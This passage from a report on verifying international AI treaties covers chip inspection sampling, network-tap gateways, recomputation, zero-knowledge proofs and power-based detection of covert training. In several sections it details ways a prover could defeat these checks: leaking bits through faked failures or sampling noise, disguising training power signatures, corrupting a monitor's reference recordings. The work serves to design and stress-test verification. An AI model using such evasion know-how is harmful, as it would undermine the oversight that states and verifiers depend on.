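chance of examining at least one compromised chip = 1 − (1 − p)^n

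In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie suggest examining one device in a thousand. If 1,000 devices are compromised, the chance of examining at least one of them is 63 per cent. If only 100 are, the chance is just under 10 per cent, and to raise it to 90 per cent inspectors would have to examine, and so destroy, about one device in 44. In a population of a million, that is roughly 23,000 devices, worth about $700 million at $30,000 each.

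Aarne and Petrie would also assign finished devices to buyers at random. A buyer who gets a tenth of all devices would then receive only about a tenth of the compromised ones. To get 100 compromised devices, that buyer would have to slip about 1,000 into production, which would bring the chance of detection back to 63 per cent.

These figures assume that inspectors recognise a trojan whenever they examine one. If they recognise only half, the 63 per cent falls to 39. Software is getting better at reading microscope images. Science to Startup summarises research on SAMSEM, a tool that traces the metal wiring in them. Its error rate was as low as 0.72 per cent on chips it had been trained on and 5.53 per cent on unfamiliar ones. On a chip with 80 billion transistors, even the lower rate could produce a huge number of false differences. Inspecting only the part that handles security would be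 easier, which is one reason to keep a guarantee processor simple.

More fundamentally, sampling can only show that a chip matches its design. If the designer put the hidden function into the design itself, every chip will match. Experts therefore have to examine the design too, but a subtle weakness may look like an ordinary engineering choice. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, deliberately weakened two public encryption standards.

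In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) surveyed ways to check a chip from design through manufacture and found that no single technique gives enough protection. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), this conclusion concerns a highly capable adversary, and nobody can patch the flaws once the chips are in use. Some of these flaws come from components the designer bought from another company, and others from changes to the silicon's chemistry rather than its wiring. An adversary might also replace a whole piece of silicon during packaging.

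Ilhan and colleagues recommend combining several checks, applying the strictest ones to the most critical chips and using neutral inspectors. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, from Flashbots, a research organisation in the blockchain industry, is more hopeful and describes a verifiable supply chain as "within reach". The two views are compatible if the chip is small and designed for inspection from the start, but today's AI chips are neither small nor designed for inspection.

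### China's suspicions and NVIDIA's answer

In the summer of 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over concerns that the H20, an AI chip NVIDIA had made for the Chinese market, could be tracked or shut down remotely. NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, responded in a blog post on 5 August (Brodkin, 2025, *Nvidia warns of “disaster” if it has to put kill switch*). The post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, denies that the company's chips have any of these things and opposes laws that would require them.

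Reber mainly objects that a built-in switch gives hackers and hostile states a single point to attack. His example is the Clipper Chip, which the NSA introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while keeping a way in for the government. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and its existence undermined users' trust. Reber does accept optional software that the customer knows about and controls.

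The objection is strongest against licences and remote shutdown, because an error in the licensing system or a stolen signing key could disable hospitals and research centres along with any covert project. The objection is weaker against attestation, which gives nobody control over the chip and which NVIDIA already sells as a security feature. The guarantee processor would also be an open design that both sides could examine, whereas Reber objects most strongly to secret backdoors.

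NVIDIA's denial can't settle the matter for China, because a company with a secret agreement would issue the same denial. An honest company might also be unaware of a change that someone else made during manufacture. The 2025 denial concerned existing chips, but the American defence bill of December 2026 would require businesses to track chips. Chinese officials could reasonably read the bill as confirmation that future American chips will be tracked.

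### A design that both sides could accept

Aarne and Petrie consider two ways around this distrust. In one, rival states would design the security components together from scratch, and every engineer would have to justify each choice to experts from the other side, which would make it harder to pass off a weakness as a technical necessity. They think joint design would matter most for the enclosure, since physical defences are harder to check mathematically than software or the logic of a simple chip.

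In the other, each bloc would build its own guarantee processor, and every AI chip would have one of each. If the outputs differed, the device would lock. A false report would need the same hidden flaw in both processors, which rivals are unlikely to arrange. As an illustration, Aarne and Petrie suggest that the overhead would rise from 5 to 10 per cent of the AI chip's cost. The part that compares the outputs would still need protection that both blocs trust, perhaps one enclosure inside another.

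This would make false reports much harder but might make sabotage easier. If any disagreement locks the device, either bloc could shut down the other's chips by making its own processor give a wrong answer. A disagreement could trigger an inspection instead, but that would let a suspicious chip run for longer.

If serious work on any of these designs began at the start of 2027, it would reach widespread use between mid-2032 and early 2035, given the development and rollout times that Ansari cites. These chips might be ready for the long pause that starts in 2035 in the AI Futures Project's scenario. But the deal in that scenario is made in 2029, and for the first years after it the verifier would need a method that works with the chips already installed.

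Baker and colleagues therefore also recommend separate monitoring devices. Engineers can build these for security alone and, if they turn out to be flawed, replace them without scrapping the AI chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a version in which the two sides don't need a processor they both trust.

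## Can a data centre's declared work be checked without exposing secrets?

To confirm what a data centre's chips did, a verifier would ideally inspect the models, data and code, but the prover (the party being checked) wants to keep these secret from rivals. Most recent designs therefore check the work in two stages. While the chips run, the verifier collects only hash commitments, short fingerprints that commit the prover to the content of its records without revealing it. Later, the verifier picks some records at random, and a sealed facility reruns the work behind them and reports whether the results match.

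### Snapshots of a training run

The idea of checking training through saved snapshots comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). A chip would pause at random moments and copy the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, from its memory. The moments would be random because a prover that knew them in advance could swap in harmless weights just before the copy. The prover would store each copy, and the verifier would get a hash of it.

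The prover would also keep a transcript of each training run, containing the data in order, the settings and a series of intermediate versions of the model. For any snapshot the verifier asks about, the prover would have to produce a transcript that leads to those weights. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing as the original, so Shavit uses a shortcut from a 2021 method for proving who trained a model. The verifier picks a few pairs of consecutive versions, repeats the training steps between them, and checks that the result comes close to the later version. These checks run on a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection.

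A prover might forge a transcript that ends at the right weights but leaves out the forbidden data. Researchers had already fooled the 2021 method with forgeries, and Shavit left the general problem open. One partial defence is to make the prover commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it can't know which weights the chips will save. This defence does not obviously extend to reinforcement learning, where the training data may not exist until the run is under way. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed detecting such forgeries as an open research problem.

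Shavit's snapshots also depend on the chip's own firmware, which the prover may have tampered with. Newer designs record the evidence outside the chip.

### One request, from the cable to the verdict

The most detailed of these is *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper by Cankaya, a MIRI researcher. Suppose a declared data centre runs a chatbot, and a customer asks it to summarise a contract.

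The request arrives through a cable fitted with a network tap, a device that copies passing traffic. The tap hashes all traffic on the cable in small groups, including the request and the answer, without interpreting it. The prover and the verifier both receive the hashes. The prover calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap has sent the verifier nothing else. The prover then stores the traffic and writes a manifest, which might list hashes 5,001 to 5,040 as a summary by a permitted model.

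Weeks later, the verifier happens to pick hash 5,017. The prover must feed the matching traffic into a sealed auditing facility inside its own data centre, along with the model and the details needed to repeat the work. If it can't produce data that give the recorded hash, it fails the check.

The facility contains at least three separate computer systems. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies the last. Each system rebuilds the request, runs the model again and compares the new answer with the recorded one. It can also check that the model is on the permitted list. If the checks pass on all three, the only message that leaves the facility is a confirmation for hash 5,017, so the verifier never sees the contract, the summary or the model.

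Rerunning a large model takes powerful AI chips, which are too complex for either side to trust fully. Cankaya proposes that a much simpler trusted computer send these chips the request but withhold the recorded answer. Without that answer, a compromised chip can't fake a match.

If the rerun gives a different answer, the prover may have lied or something may have broken, so the parties investigate. They also investigate if the three systems disagree, in which case the facility releases no result. But a malicious verifier could make its own system disagree on purpose, and each such "fault" could leak one bit of secret information. The parties would therefore have to agree in advance on how many faults to tolerate.

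This design suits inference better than training. A chatbot's requests and answers pass through the outside cables, and a group of a few hundred chips can handle them without help from the rest of the site. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange enormous amounts of data with each other. The verifier would have to treat the whole cluster as one sealed unit or tap the much faster internal links, and engineers don't yet know whether they can do that cheaply at scale. Network taps are therefore closer to being usable for an inference-only agreement, such as the first stage of the AI Futures Project's plan, than for a cap on training runs.

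### Glass instead of a trusted chip

Both sides need to trust the tap, because it handles all the prover's traffic and the verifier relies on its hashes. Arms controllers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust for nuclear inspections. According to Cankaya, they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Cankaya and four co-authors, describes a gateway that uses passive optical splitters instead of a shared processor. In their simplest form, these are glass fibres fused together so that light entering one also travels down another. A splitter has no software or circuits, so both sides can inspect it with a microscope.

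The verifier supplies the processor that calculates the hashes. A splitter on its output gives the prover a copy of everything it sends, so the prover can check it. The prover's device forwards the hashes on a fixed schedule so that the verifier can't hide messages in their timing. A second splitter lets the verifier's processor confirm that the prover forwarded the hashes unchanged.

The gateway also overwrites message fields that the sender can fill freely, such as the port number, with random numbers. Otherwise, the sender could transmit one hidden bit by choosing port 5001 instead of 5000. Either side could hide a message in numbers it chose alone, so each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

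Even hashes can reveal secrets if they cover too little text. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a typical vocabulary has about 200,000 of them. If each hash covered one token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could hash every possible token in that wrapper and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many messages together.

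The prover has to store the original traffic for as long as the verifier might ask about it. For a site with 100,000 chips, a deliberately pessimistic estimate is 1,260 petabytes a year, which would fit on about €22.5 million worth of hard drives, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a site.

The gateway is meant to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving through the cables. It doesn't stop the work itself, so a prover could still train a forbidden model and use it inside the building. It also doesn't limit hidden messages coming in. Guards and sensors have to deal with radio signals, power lines and people carrying storage devices. Some leakage is unavoidable. By faking hardware failures at chosen moments, a prover with 200,000 chips could send out roughly a thousand bits a day without exceeding a normal failure rate. That is far too little to steal a model, but more than enough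 to report that a secret experiment had worked.

### Why 3,200 checks can be enough

Suppose a fraction p of the prover's records is false. One random check misses the false records with probability 1 − p, and k independent checks all miss them with probability (1 − p)^k. So

chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, 3,200 checks have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. When a fraction p of the records is false, about 3/p checks give a 95 per cent chance, so the verifier needs about 300 checks if 1 per cent of the records are false and 30,000 if 0.01 per cent are.

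The number of records that must be checked doesn't depend on the total, just as a poll of a large country needs no more respondents than a poll of a small one. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. Checking 3,200 of those requests would mean rerunning about one in five million.

However, 0.1 per cent of a larger site is a larger violation. A treaty that caps training runs at a fixed size therefore needs more checks as the number of chips grows. Shavit's figures for chip inspections show the increase. Suppose inspectors want a 90 per cent chance of catching, within a month, a run that reaches twice a limit of about 10^25 FLOP. They would have to examine about 7 chips a year if the owner has 1,000 H100s, 770 if it has 100,000, and 77,000 if it has 10 million. For a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimated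 that the job would take about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. There are now about twice as many chips, so the number of inspectors would roughly double.

The formula also assumes that the verifier randomly chooses which records to check, after the prover has committed to them. A prover who could predict the choice would falsify only records the verifier would not check. As with the search for hidden circuits, the result depends on the verifier recognising a false record when it checks one.

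The main limit of sampling is that it can only test records that exist, so it can't reveal undeclared work. The verifier has to look for that in other ways, such as measuring the chips' power use.

The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of reruns. For an honest prover to have a 95 per cent chance of passing all 3,200, no more than about one rerun in 62,000 could fail by accident.

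### Why a rerun can give a different answer

Accidental mismatches arise mainly because computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the sum to 100, adds the other 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A language model performs billions of additions for each token, and AI chips split these sums in different ways depending on the hardware, the software and how many requests they process at once.

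If a verifier accepts small differences, a prover can use them to leak data. A chatbot normally chooses each token partly at random from several likely ones. Even if the verifier controls the random choices, the remaining uncertainty lets the prover hide about 0.1 bit in each token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 chips working at full capacity could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They expect any other leak through the gateway to be far smaller than this worst case.

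The differences are mostly predictable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran popular inference software repeatedly on NVIDIA chips. The results were identical to the last bit as long as the chip type, software versions, number format, division of work between chips and batch size (the number of requests processed together) stayed the same. Two A100 chips from different cloud companies also gave identical results. Of these conditions, only the batch size normally changes while a model is running, so the prover would have to record one extra whole number for each pass through the model.

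The verifier doesn't need the same chips as the prover. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several types of NVIDIA chip on an ordinary processor, and tested it on a complete pass through a model with four billion weights. If reruns are exact, a mismatch can also reveal that the prover used different hardware or software from what it declared. Another option is to rewrite the software so that the batch size doesn't affect the results. An early version reduced output by about 20 per cent, although the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports a minimal reduction for its V4 model.

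Some software is an exception because it lets parallel parts of the chip add their results in whatever order they finish, which varies from run to run. Cankaya found this only in certain code for compressed models, and an agreement could ban that code. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports a different problem in models that turn text into lists of numbers. In one compressed format, a result could shift by up to 0.03 depending on the other inputs in the batch. In Cankaya's experiments, the number of other requests affected the result, but their content did not. For formats like the one in *Signed but Steerable*, the prover would have to record entire batches, and the facility would have to rerun other customers' requests as well.

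These exact matches are for inference, but the evidence for training is thinner. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that reruns sampled blocks of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) but still accepts small numerical differences. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that the system adds 11 to 36 per cent to the cost of training. For a model with 14 billion weights, it also stores 179 to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples.

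### Wiping the memory

Since the gateway can't prevent hidden work inside the building, the verifier might try to erase the results of that work. In a memory-erasure check, the verifier fills a machine's memory with random data that can't be compressed, then asks for randomly chosen pieces and allows very little time for the reply. If part of a model is still hidden in the memory, the random data won't all fit, and the machine has to fetch the missing pieces from elsewhere within that time.

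The delay would reveal that a machine was fetching data from a drive or another server instead of its main memory. Main memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds, while even a very fast solid-state drive takes several microseconds. Fetching data from another server adds one or two microseconds. Cankaya estimates that wiping the working memory of a whole group of servers would take tens of minutes, and wiping their drives hours. The chips can't do their normal work during the wiping.

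Regular wipes could limit how far a hidden training run gets, much as short chip licences would. If the verifier wiped every machine each week, a run on a thousand H100s would get only about a quarter of the way to the limit in MIRI's draft treaty between wipes. The prover would then have to start again or have hidden a copy where the wipe didn't reach, such as the reserve space on drives, which may be hard to erase. Nobody has yet shown that a timing check over the network can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's, so inspectors might have to disconnect the machines from each other first.

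### Proof without a rerun

A zero-knowledge proof could make the sealed facility unnecessary. It is a mathematical certificate that a calculation followed certain rules, and anyone can check it without seeing the private data. To produce one for an AI model, the prover has to translate every step of the model's calculation into a form suited to cryptography, which takes far longer than running the model.

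Xia and colleagues measured the overhead on a single A100 chip. The table gives their results for inputs of 2,048 tokens, and the last row shows what zkLLM's developers reported for a complete model.

| Task | Weights in the model | Time to produce the proof | Compared with doing the task normally |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of a model, one pass | 7 billion | 48 seconds | 249 times as long |
| One fine-tuning step | 7 billion | 253 seconds | 11,100 times as long |
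| One fine-tuning step | 13 billion | 327 seconds | Not measured |
| Complete model, one pass | 13 billion | 803 seconds | Not reported |

At these speeds, no developer could prove every answer, but it could prove a random sample. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips out of a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 answers a day from a model with 13 billion weights. If all the proofs were valid, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of all answers broke the rules. A model 100 times as large would need about 1,000 chips for the same assurance, provided that proving time keeps growing as slowly with model size as it did in the zkLLM tests.

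Proving a whole training run is much harder. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) notes that an earlier system took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. The zkLLMPoT system instead proves that a finished model reaches a claimed result, however long the training took. This makes the proof feasible, but it is of little use for enforcing a cap on compute because it doesn't establish how many operations the training used.

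*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that a proof of training hides the data and the model but not the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. The proofs' calculations also use whole numbers, and reproducing a chip's exact rounding inside a proof remains unsolved.

A valid proof can also mislead. Xia and colleagues describe an attack in which the prover chooses weights that make a large model equivalent to a much smaller one. The proof is still correct, but the chips could have done the work with a fraction of the computation. Under a treaty, a prover might use this attack to make its chips appear occupied with declared work while they ran something else.

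### What engineers have built so far

Pilot systems are only starting to appear. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, describes two of its own in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. It is building a recomputation system with network taps on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. The system uses a statistical method to compare answers, allowing for small rounding differences. Amodo is also experimenting with memory wipes, though Cankaya calls that work early-stage.

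The other pilot may be more informative about cheating. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted racks of H100 servers with monitoring equipment and invited a government-funded team to attack it. The attackers control the test plan and publish the results, including failures. This is better than letting developers test their own security, but Amodo's article describes work in progress and gives no success rates for either pilot.

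Tests of the separate parts have found some failures. Xia and colleagues found that a modified version of the zkLLM code still accepted a proof after the model's weights were altered, because the code did not tie the weights to the claim. They traced this to the software rather than the underlying mathematics, but a treaty would depend on the software. Another proof system failed in every configuration they tried on a model with seven billion weights.

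The gateway exists only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled 39 megabits per second, while a single data-centre cable often carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have already built devices that clean traffic at the higher speed, so Cankaya and colleagues expect no fundamental obstacle. They estimate that a small team could build a demonstration with one AI server, one gateway and one verification server in a few months. Specialists in both computer and physical security would then need to try to break it.

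## Can electrical measurements reveal undeclared training?

Undeclared training leaves no record for a verifier to rerun, but it uses electricity, which the verifier can measure without trusting the prover's chips or software. The measurements might show that chips are training a model when they should only be running one, or that they are doing more computing than the prover declared. So far, the evidence is much better for detecting training than for detecting extra computing.

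### The rhythm of training

A model produces an answer by passing data forward through its layers. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change and takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass, and then an update, which changes the weights. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the arithmetic circuits do less work and the current dips. When thousands of chips train one model, they also pause together to exchange results, and the power draw of the whole cluster rises and falls about once a second.

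A verifier can detect these changes with a Rogowski coil, a loop that clamps around a power cable and senses the magnetic field of the current. The prover's software can alter the current by changing what the chip does, but it can't falsify the coil's measurement of that current. The verifier still needs access to the building and a way to protect the coil from tampering.

### Examples of forbidden work, or only of permitted work

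A verifier could interpret the readings by training a classifier on labelled examples of permitted and forbidden work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a coil to the supply of one H200, a newer relative of the H100, and recorded the current while it ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier needed only five seconds of current to distinguish training, inference and other work, even for models it had not seen.

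In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) built a classifier to detect training from the chips' own readings of power, temperature and memory use, covering nine types of NVIDIA chip. Over five rounds, they invented ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier. It caught every disguise it had trained on and at least 99.6 per cent of the training spread over several chips, which is encouraging because large runs need many chips. It did worst on new disguises designed by someone who had studied an earlier version of the classifier. The result holds only if the prover can't forge the readings, and the hardware to guarantee this does not yet exist.

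The alternative is a signature check, an idea from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The verifier records only the permitted work and flags anything that looks different, so it doesn't have to anticipate how a prover might disguise training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 GPU with a language model of 168 million weights. The 23.4 hours of recordings included ordinary training, five ways of hiding it, and three permitted activities: reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle.

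| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The chip's own readings | Coil outside the chip | Coil outside the chip |
| Method | Classifier | Classifier | Signature check |
| Main result | 98.2% accuracy | 97% accuracy | At least 99.9% of training windows flagged |
| Hardest unfamiliar disguises | 43–87% detected | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule | Not tested |
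| False alarms | 3.06% of non-training windows | None added by the extra rule on the recordings used to set it | One alarm in 8.8 hours |

The extra rule looks for the brief dip that a weight update causes. In the models that Gargiulo and Kulp timed, the disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so even a partly successful disguise would slow a prover's training.

Kimpson's check scores each five-second window by how much it differs from the permitted work, and raises an alarm when three of five overlapping windows score too high. On a separate test day, the chip switched between permitted inference and 188 episodes of hidden training, each lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The check caught all 188, with a median delay of 3 seconds, although in 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began.

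These results are better than the classifiers', but the comparison is not quite fair, because Kimpson left out the type of disguise that had worked best against the other two and nobody adjusted the disguises to beat the signature check. The margin was also thin. The hidden run that looked most like permitted work had a lowest score of 0.658, and the alarm threshold was 0.629.

An alarm means only that the work was unfamiliar. The check was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time during undeclared non-AI work, and it also flagged training whose updates the chip then discarded. This check suits an agreement that requires a prover to declare everything. Under a looser agreement, the verifier would spend much of its time investigating harmless software.

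### A false reference

The signature check depends on recordings of permitted work, called the reference. The model learns what permitted work looks like from one set of recordings. Kimpson used a second set to choose the alarm threshold, so that only the most unusual 5 per cent of that set would exceed it.

If the inspectors forget to record the chip while it is idle, the check flags idling as suspicious. In Kimpson's test, it was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the idle time. The verifier can see this failure, since a monitor that raises an alarm almost constantly during declared work is plainly wrong.

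The operator could secretly train a model while the inspectors record the second set. Adding 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the original 340 makes training just over 5 per cent of the total. These windows have the highest scores, so the threshold rises to their level, and detection of the hardest hidden run falls to zero. The higher threshold also reduces alarms on permitted work, so the monitor seems to the verifier to be working perfectly. Training can corrupt the first set too. When ordinary training made up 7 per cent of it, the check no longer flagged any similar training.

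An honest mistake can have the same effect. When the first set lacked idle time but the second included it, the threshold rose so far that the check missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work.

To test for silent failures, the verifier can run some training of its own and see whether the check flags it. That would expose the honest mistake, because the faulty check flagged only 0.17 per cent of ordinary training. But after the 90-second corruption, the check still flagged more than 99 per cent of ordinary training while missing the hidden run. The verifier therefore needs test cases that look almost like permitted work. It also needs to be certain that nobody is training during the recordings, which is close to what the check is meant to establish. The recordings have to cover several days, because a check using a short reference from a single day flagged 29 per cent of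 the same permitted work on other days.

### Eleven thousand alarms an hour

One alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 11,000 alarms an hour across 100,000 chips. If covert training is rare, Bayes' rule implies that nearly all of them would be false.

The false-alarm rate is also very uncertain. The alarm came during 8.35 hours of idling. The test day also included 28 minutes of permitted inference without an alarm, but such a short test can't rule out 6.3 false alarms an hour per chip, or 630,000 an hour across the site. As a rule of thumb, after t hours without an alarm, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/t. To show that 100,000 chips would raise at most one false alarm a day, the verifier would need 7.2 million chip-hours without an alarm. The whole site could provide that in three days, if the verifier knew that nobody was cheating at the time.

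Pooling the alarms could greatly reduce the burden, because chips training one model work in sync and should set off their alarms together. Suppose the verifier divides the site into groups of 100 chips and acts only when five chips in a group start an alarm within the same ten seconds. If false alarms occurred independently, at a rate of one per 8.8 chip-hours, the whole site would have fewer than one false group alarm a year.

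However, they would not be fully independent, because a software update or a sudden rush of customers could make many chips behave unusually at once. A prover might also spread a covert run across groups, so the verifier should group chips by which ones can exchange data quickly.

Follow-up checks would reduce the remaining false alarms. If an automatic second check had a 1 per cent false-alarm rate and its errors were independent of the first check's, it would cut 11,000 false alarms an hour to 110. A third such check would cut them to about one. The verifier could then have the sealed facility rerun the work declared for the flagged minute, or ask the operator to explain.

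Nobody has tested the signature check on several chips at once, on a frontier-sized model, or on a site that serves many models to customers with changing needs. Pooling and follow-up checks can't make up for these gaps. Each additional permitted activity has to be added to the reference, which makes it more likely that some form of training will resemble a permitted activity.

### One meter for the whole building

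A verifier could meter the building's main supply instead of fitting 100,000 coils. The regular power swings caused by training are detectable there. According to *EasyRider* (2026), large training clusters can shed 80 to 95 per cent of their load within a fraction of a second. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a year of grid measurements by the American utility Dominion that showed a cycle about every 2.5 seconds, which engineers first mistook for a grid stability problem.

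Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector for this rhythm and tested it on simulated power readings. The pace of a real run drifts, so the detector uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research to look for a rhythm that persists but changes slowly. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per five-minute window.

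That rate would still produce about three false alarms a day at every site, so Kimpson and colleagues combine the scores from successive windows. The method resembles a series of bets against the prover's honesty, at odds that would be fair if the prover were honest. The verifier starts with a stake of 1, which grows after a suspicious window and shrinks after an ordinary one. A score that only 1 per cent of honest windows would reach multiplies the stake by five. The alarm is raised when the stake passes 1,000, as it would after five such scores in a row. An honest prover has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of triggering the alarm, however long the verifier watches.

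The strongest disguise tested hid training in up to 73 per cent of windows. The combined test still caught 44 per cent of the disguised runs within an hour and 87 per cent within a day, but some of the remaining 13 per cent would probably have escaped however long the test ran. In small experiments, this disguise required 93 per cent more computing to train an equally good model.

A site's operator may also remove the rhythm for innocent reasons, since power swings can damage equipment and destabilise the grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that smoothing software removed the training pulses from a real cluster's power draw and slowed the work by less than 3 per cent. In simulation, Kimpson and colleagues' detector still worked with a similar kind of smoothing, but they have not tried it on a real site. An agreement could restrict smoothing,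 though grid operators would have good reason to object. It could instead require a meter closer to the chips, which would lose some of the convenience of a single meter.

The method also suits a ban on all training better than a cap on its size. If a site may train small models, detecting the electrical rhythm of training doesn't show a violation, because the method can't measure how large a run is. Ansari adds that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as the two workloads grow more alike.

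### How much computing did the electricity pay for?

To enforce a cap, the verifier would like to convert the electricity a chip used into a number of operations, but some operations use much more energy than others. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules per operation on an A100, an older NVIDIA chip. The figure depended mainly on how many digits the chip used for each number. The same energy could therefore run about 25 times as many of the operations that use the least energy as of those that use the most.

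Even if the verifier knows the declared number format, the energy needed for a given amount of computation still varies twofold. Kimpson and colleagues hid extra work equal to 41 per cent of a chip's capacity without using more energy than a run doing only the declared work could. They calculated an upper limit of 116 per cent, which can exceed 100 because the hidden work may use a faster format than the declared work.

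Recomputation can narrow this range by showing how much energy the declared work needs. This lowers the limit to 34 per cent, or to 5.9 per cent with further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's idle power. Both figures require the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, which no verifier can yet read reliably from outside.

There is no such limit yet for many chips together. If 5.9 per cent applied to a site of 100,000 H100s, the hidden share could perform 10^24 operations in about two days, but would need more than five years for 10^27. Even under favourable assumptions, energy accounting could support a high cap but not the lower one in MIRI's draft treaty. Scher and colleagues expect power readings to provide only "some clues", and would combine them with cameras, on-chip mechanisms and inspectors.

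### Following the power lines

Electricity meters could also make hidden sites easier to find. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that sixteen H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. Only 6 of 796 larger buildings in one set of measurements had as steady a load as chips running around the clock, so a small site with its own meter should stand out. The Canadian utility BC Hydro has already compared readings along its power lines to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. Parshall estimates that a typical growing site used 20 to 40 kilowatts. BC Hydro cut the annual theft by more than 80 per cent.

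A cheat could instead hide the chips behind the meter of a factory or large office. Parshall estimates that 235,000 American sites use enough power to conceal a group of 16 chips. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 130 such groups, and fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one within two years. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need only 13 groups, and the same chance of detection would require about 24,000 inspections a year, close to the 30,000 the American workplace safety agency carries out. By the same arithmetic, a run of 10^24 FLOP in two groups would require about 91,000 a year.

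These estimates assume that inspectors recognise every hidden group they visit, that the chips use grid power, and that nobody has falsified the meter readings. The last assumption is reasonable for a government watching companies on its own territory, but not for a foreign verifier without its own meters on the grid.

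## Can a ban on research be verified when little computing power is needed?

A cap on training compute limits what a model can do only while training methods stay the same. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations by changing the model's design, the training procedure or the data, which is called algorithmic progress. Under a fixed cap, the best legal model therefore gets better every year, and a party that cheats needs a smaller hidden cluster to reach any given level of ability. For this reason, MIRI's draft treaty bans some research as well as large training runs, so a verifier has to check what people are working on.

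### How fast a fixed limit loosens

An older estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold drop each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares this with the price of running open models at a fixed test score, which fell 3.2-fold a year after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

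Newer estimates are higher and less certain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of ability and estimated that the compute needed for a given ability falls about six-fold a year. Their range, from no improvement to 50-fold, is so wide because the estimate depends on how much ability rises with extra compute, which they could measure in only three families of Meta's Llama models. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from three-fold to 60-fold.

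The table shows how a treaty limit fixed at 10^24 FLOP would loosen in effect if research continued as before and algorithms became three or six times more efficient each year.

| Years after the start | A legal run matches an original run of (3× a year) | (6× a year) | Limit that would hold ability constant (3× a year) | (6× a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^23 |
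| 3 | 3 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^22 | 5 × 10^21 |
| 5 | 2 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^21 | 1 × 10^20 |

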